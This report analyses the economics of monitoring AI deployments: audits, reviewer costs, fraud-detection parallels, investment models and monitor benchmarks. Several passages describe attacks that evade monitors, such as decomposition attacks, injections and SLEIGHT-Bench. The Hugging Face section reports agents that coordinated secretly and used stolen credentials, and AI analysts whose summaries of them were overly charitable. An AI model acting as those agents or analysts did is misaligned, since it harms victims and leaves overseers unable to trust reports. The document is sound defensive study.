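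The deployer can also audit a larger share of the sessions most likely to be misses. Suppose eight of the 10 missed sessions are among the 10% of unflagged sessions with the highest probe scores. Auditing half of that group takes as much compute as auditing a random 5% of all unflagged sessions, and finds an average of four harmful sessions a week instead of 0.5. It doesn't measure misses in the other 90% of unflagged traffic, so the deployer should also audit a smaller random share of those sessions. To estimate total misses, it then has to divide the number found in each group by the share of that group it audited. Each miss found in a group with a 50% audit represents about two missed sessions, and each one found in a group with a 1% audit represents about 100.

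These calculations assume that the expensive monitor makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, the 5% audit produces about 47 false flags a week and finds at most one or two harmful sessions in most weeks, so people must check the flags before counting them as misses. If the monitor catches only 90% of the harmful sessions it reads, the limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 3.3 ÷ n. If the probe and the expensive monitor miss the same kinds of harmful session, the audit will not find them however many sessions it covers.

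Deployers can look for some of the cascade's blind spots by running known harmful sessions through it. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. A few hundred test sessions are enough because every one is harmful. If the cascade catches all of 300 test sessions, the deployer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of sessions like those. However, real attackers may behave in ways the test sessions don't cover.

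## Human review and investigation

The final stage of a cascade is usually human review, which can easily cost more than all the automated stages before it. Suppose a deployer handles a million sessions a day and its monitors flag 10,000 of them. At ten minutes each, the flags take 1,667 hours to review. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on flags, the deployer needs 278 reviewers on duty every day, or about 390 on the payroll to cover weekends. At $30 an hour, the shifts cost about $66,700 a day, or $6.67 per flag.

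The compute that produces the flags costs much less than the reviewers. The probe and LLM monitor from the previous section's example cost $1,375 a day, about a fiftieth of what the deployer pays the reviewers. If the LLM monitor read every session, the compute would cost $25,000 a day. Spending more on compute can therefore save money on staff. A further automated check at 50 cents per flag would cost $5,000 a day for 10,000 flags, and it would pay for itself if it removed 750 of them, provided those 750 were harmless.

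A deployer can often rent more chips the same day, but hiring and training reviewers takes weeks or months. If 11,000 flags arrive each day and the team can clear 10,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day, and after a month a new flag waits three days. Card issuers have the same problem. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes delays of a few minutes to several days, depending on the risk, before an investigator checks an alert and blocks the card. A thief can keep spending in the meantime, and the paper proposes feeding those later purchases into the detector as extra evidence.

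### Precision among the top flags

If people can review k flagged sessions a day and the deployer sends them the k highest-scoring ones, the measure that matters is precision at k, the share of those sessions that are harmful. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because, when one session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The best monitor can depend on k. In the table below, 100 of the day's million sessions are harmful, and the results for both monitors are invented.

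| Reviews a day (k) | Reviewers on duty | Harmful sessions in monitor A's top k | Harmful sessions in monitor B's top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 20 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 56 | 55 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 278 | 95 | 80 |

Monitor A would do better on a test of recall at a 1% false positive rate, because that rate produces about 10,000 flags. But a deployer with 14 reviewers should choose monitor B. Its precision at k is 12%, compared with 4% for monitor A, so the same staff would see three times as many harmful sessions.

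Extra reviewers become less valuable as they work further down the ranking. If reviewers recognise every harmful session they open, the first 14 using monitor B find 60 harmful sessions, at $56 per session found. The next 42 reviewers find 12 more, at $840 per session, and the last 222 find only eight more, at about $6,660 per session. If a miss costs $1,000 on average, employing 56 reviewers is better than employing 14 or 278.

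When sessions differ in stakes and length, reviewers should rank them by expected loss per minute of review rather than by probability of harm alone. A chat that takes five minutes to read and has a 2% chance of causing $10,000 of damage has an expected loss of $200, or $40 per minute of review. An agent's record with a 5% chance of causing $20,000 of damage has an expected loss of $1,000, but if it takes an hour to read, that is only about $17 per minute, so the reviewer should open the chat first.

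Attackers can also exploit a fixed ranking by learning which kinds of flag reviewers never reach. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats the choice of alerts as a contest between an attacker and a defender with a limited inspection budget. One case study uses 284,807 card transactions, 482 of them fraudulent. Deployers can make their reviews less predictable by reserving a few for randomly chosen flags lower in the ranking.

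### Fraud research with limited reviewers

*Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) observes that fraud researchers rarely, if ever, include in their models the resource constraints that real fraud teams face, such as limits on staff.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018), written with an industrial partner, is an exception. It uses a stream of more than 75 million real transactions from a three-year period. In its setup, investigators check a small number of the riskiest cards each day and report the results promptly. Labels for all other transactions arrive days later, once customers have had time to report payments they didn't make. The main measure of a detector is its precision among the few cards that investigators can check.

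Delayed labels can easily outnumber the prompt ones from investigators. If investigators check 100 cards a day, a week's work might yield several hundred labelled transactions, while a large card processor could have a million older ones with delayed labels. The investigators' findings would barely affect a single model trained on everything. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then combined their scores. This gave more precise alerts than pooling the data.

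*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same two-model design and explains that investigators' findings help the detector keep up as patterns of fraud change. Besides being old, the delayed labels can be wrong, because a missing complaint does not prove a payment was genuine. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements, so some frauds enter the training data as legitimate payments.

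A review can stop a fraud, improve the detector, or both, and the best case to review for one purpose may not be the best for the other. In active learning, people review the cases whose labels would improve the detector most, which are often hard to classify. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, argue that this suits European payments badly. Because a person has to confirm each fraud anyway, they propose minimising the number of legitimate transactions that people check. AI deployers have a stronger reason to use some reviews for learning because, unlike payment companies, they don't later receive millions of labels from customers.

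Reviewers also differ in skill. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), many of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, study how to assign cases to reviewers in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system estimates how likely each reviewer is to misjudge each case. It then assigns each batch of cases together to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving any reviewer more cases than they can handle.

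Assigning the whole batch together can reduce errors because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana would misjudge case 1 with 5% probability and case 2 with 10%, while Ben's error rates are 10% and 40%, and each has time for one case. Giving case 1 to Ana, who is better at it, leaves case 2 to Ben, for a total of 0.45 expected errors. Swapping their cases reduces the total to 0.20.

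In tests on bank-account fraud, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. But the nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the gain with real analysts is uncertain. To copy the method, a deployer would need records of its reviewers' past decisions and the right answers, which AI deployers often don't know.

### Feedback without chargebacks

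Within weeks or sometimes months, a card issuer learns from chargebacks about a large share of the frauds it approved, but not about the payments it wrongly declined. Reviewers identify some of the cases that chargebacks miss, and issuers typically turn these findings into new detection rules or training data, as *FAA Framework* (2025) describes.

Most AI harms produce no such signal, so a deployer that receives few complaints may have a good monitor or one that misses nearly all harms. Random audits of unflagged traffic can help tell which is true, but they rely on a reviewer or another monitor, either of which may be wrong.

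Deployers can check reviewers by giving two of them the same flags without telling either what the other decided. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 flags. At least one of them is wrong each time, so at least 30 of their 400 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because both may make the same mistake on other flags.

Planted test cases reveal shared mistakes as well. The deployer adds simulated or recorded harmful sessions to the queue and counts how many the reviewers identify. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a team does 500 reviews a day and 1% of them are planted cases, the deployer gets 100 results in 20 days. If reviewers catch 80 of them, the team's recall on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. Measuring one reviewer takes far longer. A reviewer who handles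 36 flags a day would see about 80 planted cases in a year, so a deployer worried about individuals would need to plant more.

These tests use little review time, but realistic cases take work to write. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted sessions, perhaps because they are all unusually short or use accounts created the same day, their measured recall will be too high. The test cases also become outdated as attackers change their methods. A deployer can base new cases on confirmed incidents, but only for kinds of harm it has already found.

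### False alarms and tired reviewers

Banks' money-laundering controls show how many false alarms a large review operation can generate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among those that tracked law enforcement follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry. If both rates held generally, one alert in 625 would lead to an inquiry.

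That figure overstates the waste, because several alerts can go into one report and the authorities may use a report without contacting the bank. The Bank Policy Institute's members also want lighter reporting rules, which gives them a reason to emphasize the waste. Still, the 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work, and those who reviewed alerts spent most of their time on ones that did not lead to a report.

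People also get worse at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These percentages may not apply to reading transcripts, but reviewers are in a similar position when only 1% of the flags in their queue are correct. Planted cases may therefore improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it, if there are enough of them to make harmful sessions noticeably less rare.

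Repeated alerts also cause fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that New York clinicians' acceptance of computer reminders dropped by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Some clinicians may have had good reasons to ignore the extra reminders, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic found that people approving a coding agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, which is more worrying and closer to the deployer's situation.

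Reviewers who are tired or hurried can catch fewer harmful sessions from a longer queue. Suppose the 14 reviewers with monitor B spend ten minutes on each of 500 flags and recognise 90% of the 60 harmful sessions, catching 54. If the deployer lowers the monitor's threshold to improve recall, and the reviewers must cover 2,000 flags in the same time, they have two and a half minutes for each. The longer queue contains 72 harmful sessions, but if the reviewers recognise only 60% of them, they catch 43, and overall recall falls.

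The material reviewers read can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. AI deployers whose reviewers read about child abuse or suicide should budget for counselling, time away from the queue and higher turnover. These costs raise the price of a review above the $6.67 in the example.

### How far AI can replace reviewers

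An investigating agent could do much of this reading. Suppose it costs $1 per flag and clears 8,000 of the 10,000 daily flags as harmless. The agent then costs $10,000 a day and people review the other 2,000 for about $13,300, so the daily cost falls from $66,700 to $23,300. If the agent wrongly clears five harmful sessions a day that people would have caught, the switch saves money only if each miss costs less than about $8,700.

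Payment researchers are pursuing the same idea. The system in *FAA Framework* uses LLMs to gather and analyse evidence after a card-fraud alert, which had been the analyst's job. The decision to let such a system close cases alone depends on its error rate, which a deployer can learn only by having people check some of the cases it closes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) bases the decision on recent audit evidence as well as review workload. Recent evidence is important because an AI investigator that did well last year may face different attacks now.

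Human review faced a much harder test when outside researchers investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks and compares the length of the 1,300 transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. If all three investigators had read for six eight-hour days without a break, at 250 words a minute, they would have finished the equivalent of about 24 novels, or 0.2% of the text.

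They relied on AI instead, using the roughly $400,000 of model time mentioned earlier. That is about $22,000 per investigator per day worked, far more than most investigators earn in a day. In routine review, people cost much more than compute, but here compute cost more because so few people had so much to read.

The AI analysts read quickly but sometimes judged badly. Albergotti describes how some of them adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating and gave overly charitable accounts. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials in an attempt to deceive Hugging Face, and the AI analyst failed to clearly identify this as malicious. A second AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the attacking agents coordinated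 their plans.

The second check failed because it repeated the first one's mistake. The investigators did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. They did not see either analyst lie outright. An analyst from another developer might have made different mistakes, although reading millions of words of another agent's justifications could sway any language model.

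Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned their dependence on AI could weaken the investigation. Albergotti goes further, treating the episode as evidence that people cannot rely on AI to counter AI. That seems too strong, since the investigators spotted the misleading accounts and could not have covered the material without AI. The case does show that a fluent summary from an AI analyst is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

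People can check such summaries without rereading everything. If the AI analyst has to cite a passage for each claim, a reviewer can check 60 claims chosen at random. If all 60 are right, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the summary's claims are wrong. This check won't reveal what the analyst left out or played down, which was the problem in the Hugging Face case. To find omissions, reviewers need to read some raw passages before seeing the summary. They should probably also make the most consequential decisions themselves, such as whether to resume a training run after OpenAI's 30-minute response procedure has paused it.

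### What a deep investigation costs

OpenAI's own investigation was much larger than METR's. Staff told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that the company had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and had AI agents scan more than 7 billion logs. At one second per log, a person would need almost 1,000 working years to look at them all.

Forlini (2026) consulted three infrastructure experts for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, and they valued that compute at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini considers about $7 million a safe bet. The range mainly reflects uncertainty about which chips OpenAI used, and it implies a price of $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour. At $7 million, scanning each log cost about a tenth of a cent, so the total was high because there were so many logs.

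METR's $400,000 is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the $7 million is OpenAI's own cost, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Forlini cites a report from December 2025 that OpenAI's margin on compute was 70%. If that means computing costs are 30% of the price, METR's model use cost OpenAI about $120,000, and an outside customer might have paid about $23 million for the work that cost OpenAI $7 million. A deployer that rents its models should plan with customer prices.

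OpenAI may not have spent extra money on chips. Forlini notes that it could have taken the compute from its research budget, and an OpenAI engineer told the conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In that case OpenAI delayed research instead, and the delay could have cost it more or less than $7 million. None of these estimates includes the salaries of the staff who ran the investigation.

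Deployers should include the cost of investigations in the cost of a miss, L. Suppose a serious incident would cost $7 million to investigate, and better monitoring would lower its probability from 2% to 1% a year. The deployer would save an expected $70,000 a year on investigations, before counting any damage to the victims. Good records made at the time would also let investigators spend less on reconstructing what the agents did.

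## How much harm extra monitoring prevents

A deployer should keep adding to its monitoring budget as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. A budget can prevent more loss than it costs overall and still include wasted spending. For example, a deployer might spend $400,000 a year and prevent $800,000 of harm. If the first $216,000 prevented $684,000 of that harm, the remaining $184,000 prevented only $116,000, and the deployer would have been better off not spending that $184,000.

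### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, used this rule to model how much a company should spend on protecting data. The company's expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the damage if it does. They assume that each dollar spent on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of spending lowers it to zero.

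These assumptions suit a monitoring budget fairly well if the deployer buys the most effective checks first. Take a deployer that would lose an expected $1,000,000 a year without monitoring. If it spends z dollars, suppose the expected loss falls to

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + z ÷ 100,000).

| Spending | Expected loss that remains | Loss prevented by the next dollar | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
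| $0 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.50 | $600,000 |
| $216,000 | $316,000 | $1.00 | $532,000 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $0.40 | $600,000 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 | $1,000,000 |

The best budget is about $216,000. It leaves about $316,000 of expected loss, which the deployer should accept because preventing more would cost more than it saves. Spending $900,000 would prevent 90% of the harm but leave the deployer no better off than spending nothing.

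For any curve of this shape, let D be the expected loss without monitoring and h the spending that halves it. The next dollar prevents (D ÷ h) ÷ (1 + z ÷ h)² dollars of loss, which equals one dollar when

z = √(D × h) − h.

On such a curve the best budget is never more than 25% of D. Gordon and Loeb prove a looser limit for two broad classes of curve, on which the best budget is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of D. In the first class, spending z divides the probability of a successful attack by (1 + αz)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is and β is at least 1. The example above has β = 1. In the second class, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

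In the second class, the best budget can be zero when an attack is almost certain to succeed, because each dollar removes so little risk. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. The next dollar may therefore prevent more harm if it is spent on a smaller risk than on the largest one. For example, a deployer might prevent little harm per dollar by trying to catch misuse that someone has spread over hundreds of unconnected accounts, even if such misuse does a lot of damage.

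Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every curve that meets their assumptions, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't. On some curves that meet all of them, the best budget approaches 50% of D, and it can approach 100% if one smoothness condition is relaxed. Hausken had already published exceptions, but Willemson points out that these depart further from the original model. Some, for example, use a logistic curve, on which the first dollars have little effect and later ones have more. The later paper *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the limit to many other curves, and states that it does not always hold.

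The returns from monitoring more sessions could easily be constant rather than diminishing. Suppose all of a deployer's sessions are equally risky, and monitoring every one would cost $500,000 and prevent $900,000 of the $1,000,000 expected loss. Each dollar spent then prevents $1.80 of loss, so the deployer should monitor everything and spend 50% of the expected loss. If monitoring everything cost $1,000,000, each dollar would prevent only 90 cents of loss, and the deployer should monitor nothing. Returns diminish only if the deployer can start with its riskiest sessions or its most cost-effective monitors.

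Fixed costs can also push the budget above 37%. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and is only deciding how much to add. In the example above, a deployer that must first spend $300,000 to build a monitoring system should still spend $216,000 running it, for a total of 52% of D. It would end up about $168,000 better off. If the system cost more than about $468,000 to build, the deployer would do better without it.

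### Detection measured against compute

To apply the rule, a deployer needs to know how quickly detection improves with spending. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues provides some of the most detailed measurements. It contains about 6,200 simulated agent records, covering decomposition attacks, prompt injections and harmless work. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B. They also ran up to three of these on eight other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared recall at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless records.

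Four of those models are versions of Qwen3.5 that differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives a rough cost curve. Each monitor in the table rereads the whole record and judges the agent's latest action. The recall figures come from the benchmark. The costs assume a price of 0.1 cents per record for every billion weights, and a million records that include 100 attacks of the type in question.

| Weights | Cost | Decomposition attacks caught | Cost per extra catch | Injections caught | Cost per extra catch |
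|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $2,000 | 77.9% | $26 | 46.3% | $43 |
| 4 billion | $4,000 | 89.5% | $170 | 72.9% | $75 |
| 9 billion | $9,000 | 92.6% | $1,600 | 87.8% | $340 |
| 27 billion | $27,000 | 94.9% | $7,800 | 99.8% | $1,500 |

For decomposition attacks, the curve flattens after 4 billion weights. For injections, it keeps rising until the largest monitor catches nearly all of them. If a miss costs $1,000 on average, a deployer should choose the 4-billion-weight monitor if it is worried only about decomposition attacks, and the 9-billion-weight monitor if it is worried only about injections. At $10,000 per miss, it should choose the largest monitor in either case. Size doesn't reliably predict detection rates across model families. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with more than twice as many weights as the largest Qwen3.5, caught 93.6% of decomposition attacks but only 79.3%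 of injections.

Letting a monitor read more of the record can improve detection more than using a larger model. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 caught 83.6% of decomposition attacks when it saw only the agent's latest message, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter version caught when it saw the whole record. The two caught nearly the same share of injections.

The biggest improvement came from changing the question in Gemma's prompt, which took no extra compute because Gemma read the same text either way. When the prompt asked how malicious the tasks in a record were overall, Gemma flagged at least 63% of harmless records on the injection test, whatever the threshold. The agent had ignored the injected instructions in these records, but Gemma reacted to the instructions. When the prompt asked about the agent's latest action instead, Gemma caught 99.7% of injections while staying within the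 10% limit.

Long reasoning was the worst use of compute. The researchers compared four prompts with versions that told the monitor to reason step by step before scoring. On decomposition attacks, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens when reasoning, and its AUROC rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its AUROC fell slightly with every prompt. With one prompt, Gemma's output rose from 132 tokens per record to 10,611. At $10 per million tokens, output for a million records would cost about $106,000 instead of about $1,300.

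In another test, Qwen3.6 ran with its built-in reasoning switched on and reached its output limit before giving a score. Its AUROC dropped from 0.967 to 0.5, no better than chance, while its output more than tripled. A deployer that didn't check the scores could have paid extra for a monitor that no longer worked.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found a larger benefit from reasoning. When a weak monitor watched a stronger agent, giving the monitor more reasoning compute improved detection, and the improvement was steeper if the monitor could read the agent's own reasoning. The two results are compatible because the studies used different tasks. Most of Pramod and colleagues' monitors already separated harmful records from harmless ones well without long reasoning, so they had little room to improve. Longer reasoning probably helps more with detecting subtle misbehaviour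 by a capable agent.

The deployer may also do more good by spending the next dollar on a different kind of monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Koran and others, who found that combining three diverse monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of one.

With a 10% false positive rate, these monitors suit only an early stage of a cascade. When the researchers lowered the limit on the false positive rate to 2%, five of six combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold.

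Recall also doesn't measure how much harm a monitor prevents. On decomposition attacks, the monitors that judged actions raised their first flag between the first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only 33% to 50% of harmful records. Nearly all their other flags came earlier. Of 21 early flags that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparations such as drafting a phishing email, so a human investigator might have welcomed them. But on most models, these monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of records in which the agent went on to refuse the harmful step, and those flags use up review capacity without preventing harm. Larger models barely improved the timing, with the share of well-timed flags on decomposition attacks rising from 47% for the smallest Qwen3.5 to 52% for the largest.

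### When attackers adapt

A benchmark contains attacks that someone has already thought of. Once a deployer installs a monitor, attackers look for ways around it, so the monitor may prevent less harm than its test results suggest.

Chip cards are a good example. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the card's data can't make a working duplicate. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that chip-verified purchases rose from 3.2% of the value of US in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

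| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Total per $100 spent | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

In-person card fraud fell by 21% in a year, but the fraud rate across all card payments hardly changed. If in-person and remote fraud rates had both stayed at their 2015 levels, there would have been about $0.9 billion more in-person fraud in 2016 and about $0.8 billion less remote fraud. By that measure, the rise in remote fraud offset roughly nine-tenths of the fall in in-person fraud, although remote fraud might have grown for other reasons too.

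In Britain the offset was smaller. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), remote card fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million a year later, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. The rise in remote fraud offset about 38% of the fall in other card fraud.

Displacement can greatly reduce the best budget. In the $1,000,000 example, if half of the harm that monitoring prevents reappears in another form, each dollar spent on monitoring prevents half as much total harm, and the best budget falls from $216,000 to about $124,000. If nine-tenths reappears, the best budget is zero. What counts as displacement depends on whose losses the deployer includes. A user who switches to another company's model no longer causes losses for the first deployer, but may do just as much harm to outsiders.

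How well attackers can evade AI monitors seems to depend on how much they are free to change. Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword harmful records until the monitor missed them. It succeeded on at most 5 of 40 records in any test, but it could change only the wording, not the agent's actions. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to exploit monitors' weaknesses. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, set to a 1% false positive rate, never caught 20 of the 40 attacks in ten trials. A deployer that ran this monitor ten times on each record would pay ten times as much as for a single run and still miss half of these attacks.

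Adaptation can also make an existing monitor seem less useful than it is. If attackers know that a monitor catches a certain method, they stop using that method, and the monitor then catches almost nothing. A deployer that judged the monitor by its recent catches might switch it off, and the attackers could return to the old method. Part of the monitor's value is in deterring attacks, which the deployer's records don't show.

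### Losses without a record

Card issuers can estimate what fraud costs them from their own records because fraud is frequent and most cases are small. UK Finance counted 4.06 million cases of payment fraud in Britain in 2025, with losses of £1.28 billion, or about £315 per case. Cases rose by 11% from the year before, and losses rose by 4%.

Some AI harms resemble this. If a company's customer-service agent sometimes grants refunds it shouldn't, the company can count those refunds and add up their cost. But nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids or of agents that escape their developers' control, and a single case could cause more harm than all the others combined.

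Losses like these are heavy-tailed, so the average loss in a deployer's own records can be far too low. Suppose 9,999 incidents out of 10,000 cost $10,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The true average is about $110,000. A deployer that has recorded 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of never having had a $1 billion one, in which case its records would show an average of $10,000, about an eleventh of the true figure.

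Years without a disaster are also weak evidence. A deployer that has had none in three years can be 95% confident only that the yearly probability is below 63%. Thirty years without one would lower that limit to about 10%, but much smaller probabilities matter for a $1 billion disaster. The table applies the earlier curve, with h = $100,000, to three guesses at the yearly probability, all consistent with such a record.

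| Yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster | Expected loss without monitoring | Best budget | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | 22% |
| 1% | $10,000,000 | $900,000 | 9% |

Raising the guess from 0.01% to 0.1% makes monitoring worth paying for, and raising it from 0.1% to 1% roughly quadruples the budget. A deployer that finds all three guesses equally plausible should average the probabilities, which gives 0.37%, an expected loss of $3.7 million and a budget of about $508,000. Averaging the three budgets instead would give only $372,000. The 1% guess accounts for nine-tenths of the average expected loss, so even a small chance that it is right should have a large effect on the budget.

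Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses. In the model, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Most companies would pay more than $1 million to avoid a risk that could bankrupt them, so the best budget would be higher than the model's.

A deployer can avoid part of this problem by setting a fixed recall target. It would list the disasters it most wants to prevent, such as a user getting help with a biological weapon, choose a target such as 90% recall at a stated false positive rate, and then look for the cheapest monitors that meet it. The deployer doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster is or how much damage it would do, and it can test its progress with planted cases before any disaster happens. A fixed target also makes it harder for a manager to justify cuts by assuming smaller losses.

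But every target implies a value for the losses. If the 90% target means preventing 90% of the expected loss, it costs $900,000 on the curve above, which is the best budget only if D is $10 million. A 99% target would cost $9.9 million, which is the best budget only if D is $1 billion. Deployers can use this calculation to check whether a target is reasonable.

The marginal rule works better for frequent harms with a known monetary cost. For disasters, a recall target seems more practical, because a deployer can measure a monitor's recall on test cases but can hardly measure the probability of an event that has never happened.

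### Falling prices and growing traffic

The price of automated checks is falling so quickly that a deployer should probably recalculate its budget at least once a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, examines five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science. That score cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

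Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a fall of about 24-fold on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. None of these tests measures monitoring, but at least one of the newer, cheaper models, Luna, is also a capable monitor. It caught 96% of decomposition attacks and 97% of injections in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark when it read whole records and judged the agent's actions.

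If monitoring becomes 13 times cheaper, h in the example falls from $100,000 to about $7,700. The best budget drops from $216,000 to $80,000, and the remaining expected loss drops from $316,000 to $88,000. Monitoring also becomes worthwhile for some deployers that should have spent nothing at the old price. For example, a deployer with an expected loss of $100,000 should now spend about $20,000.

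Growing traffic, by contrast, raises the best budget. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That spending includes training, so it is only a rough guide to traffic. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that as many as 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If the deployer's traffic and expected loss both quadruple while the price of monitoring falls 13-fold, its best budget rises to $320,000, although it spends 63% less per session.

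The savings will be smaller where human reviewers do the work, since their wages aren't falling. Attackers also benefit from cheaper AI, because they can make more attempts for the same money. And as agents become more capable, a monitor that hasn't improved may miss more of what they do, so deployers may have to spend some of the savings on better monitors.

Falling prices are also a reason to keep records of conversations, where privacy rules allow it. If scanning a year's conversations with a strong monitor costs $130,000 today, in a year the same scan might cost $10,000. The later scan would be too late to stop the harm, but it could reveal accounts to ban and attacks to add to the deployer's tests.

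## Why deployers may spend too little

A deployer that counts only its own losses will underspend on monitoring whenever other people bear part of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality. The firm from the previous section expects to lose $1,000,000 a year without monitoring, and spending z dollars divides that loss by 1 + z ÷ 100,000. Its best budget is about $216,000. If the same incidents would also cost other people $3,000,000 a year without monitoring, the total loss is $4,000,000, and the best budget for society is about $532,000.

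The firm would lose money by spending the extra $316,000, because its own expected loss would fall by only $158,000. Everyone else's would fall by about $474,000. The table shows how the firm's choice depends on its share of the $4,000,000.

| Deployer's share of the loss | Its best budget | Loss to everyone that remains | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $532,000 | $632,000 | $1,165,000 |
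| 50% | $347,000 | $894,000 | $1,242,000 |
| 25% | $216,000 | $1,265,000 | $1,481,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 |
| 2.5% | $0 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

On this curve, a rule that raised the deployer's share of losses from 10% to 50% would save society about $858,000 a year. Raising it from 50% to 100% would save only another $77,000. Liability can therefore achieve most of these savings without making the deployer cover all losses.

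Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended their model to include harm to others in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They show that counting this harm raises the best budget by at most about 37% of the harm. In the example, the limit is $1.1 million and the actual increase is $316,000. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes such underinvestment as potentially rational, since each firm does what is best for itself.

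Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million runs agents that have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $1 million, which justifies a monitoring budget of $216,000. The start-up's own expected loss is at most $50,000, and its best budget is zero. Making it legally liable for all the damage would not change that unless the law also required it to hold insurance or capital.

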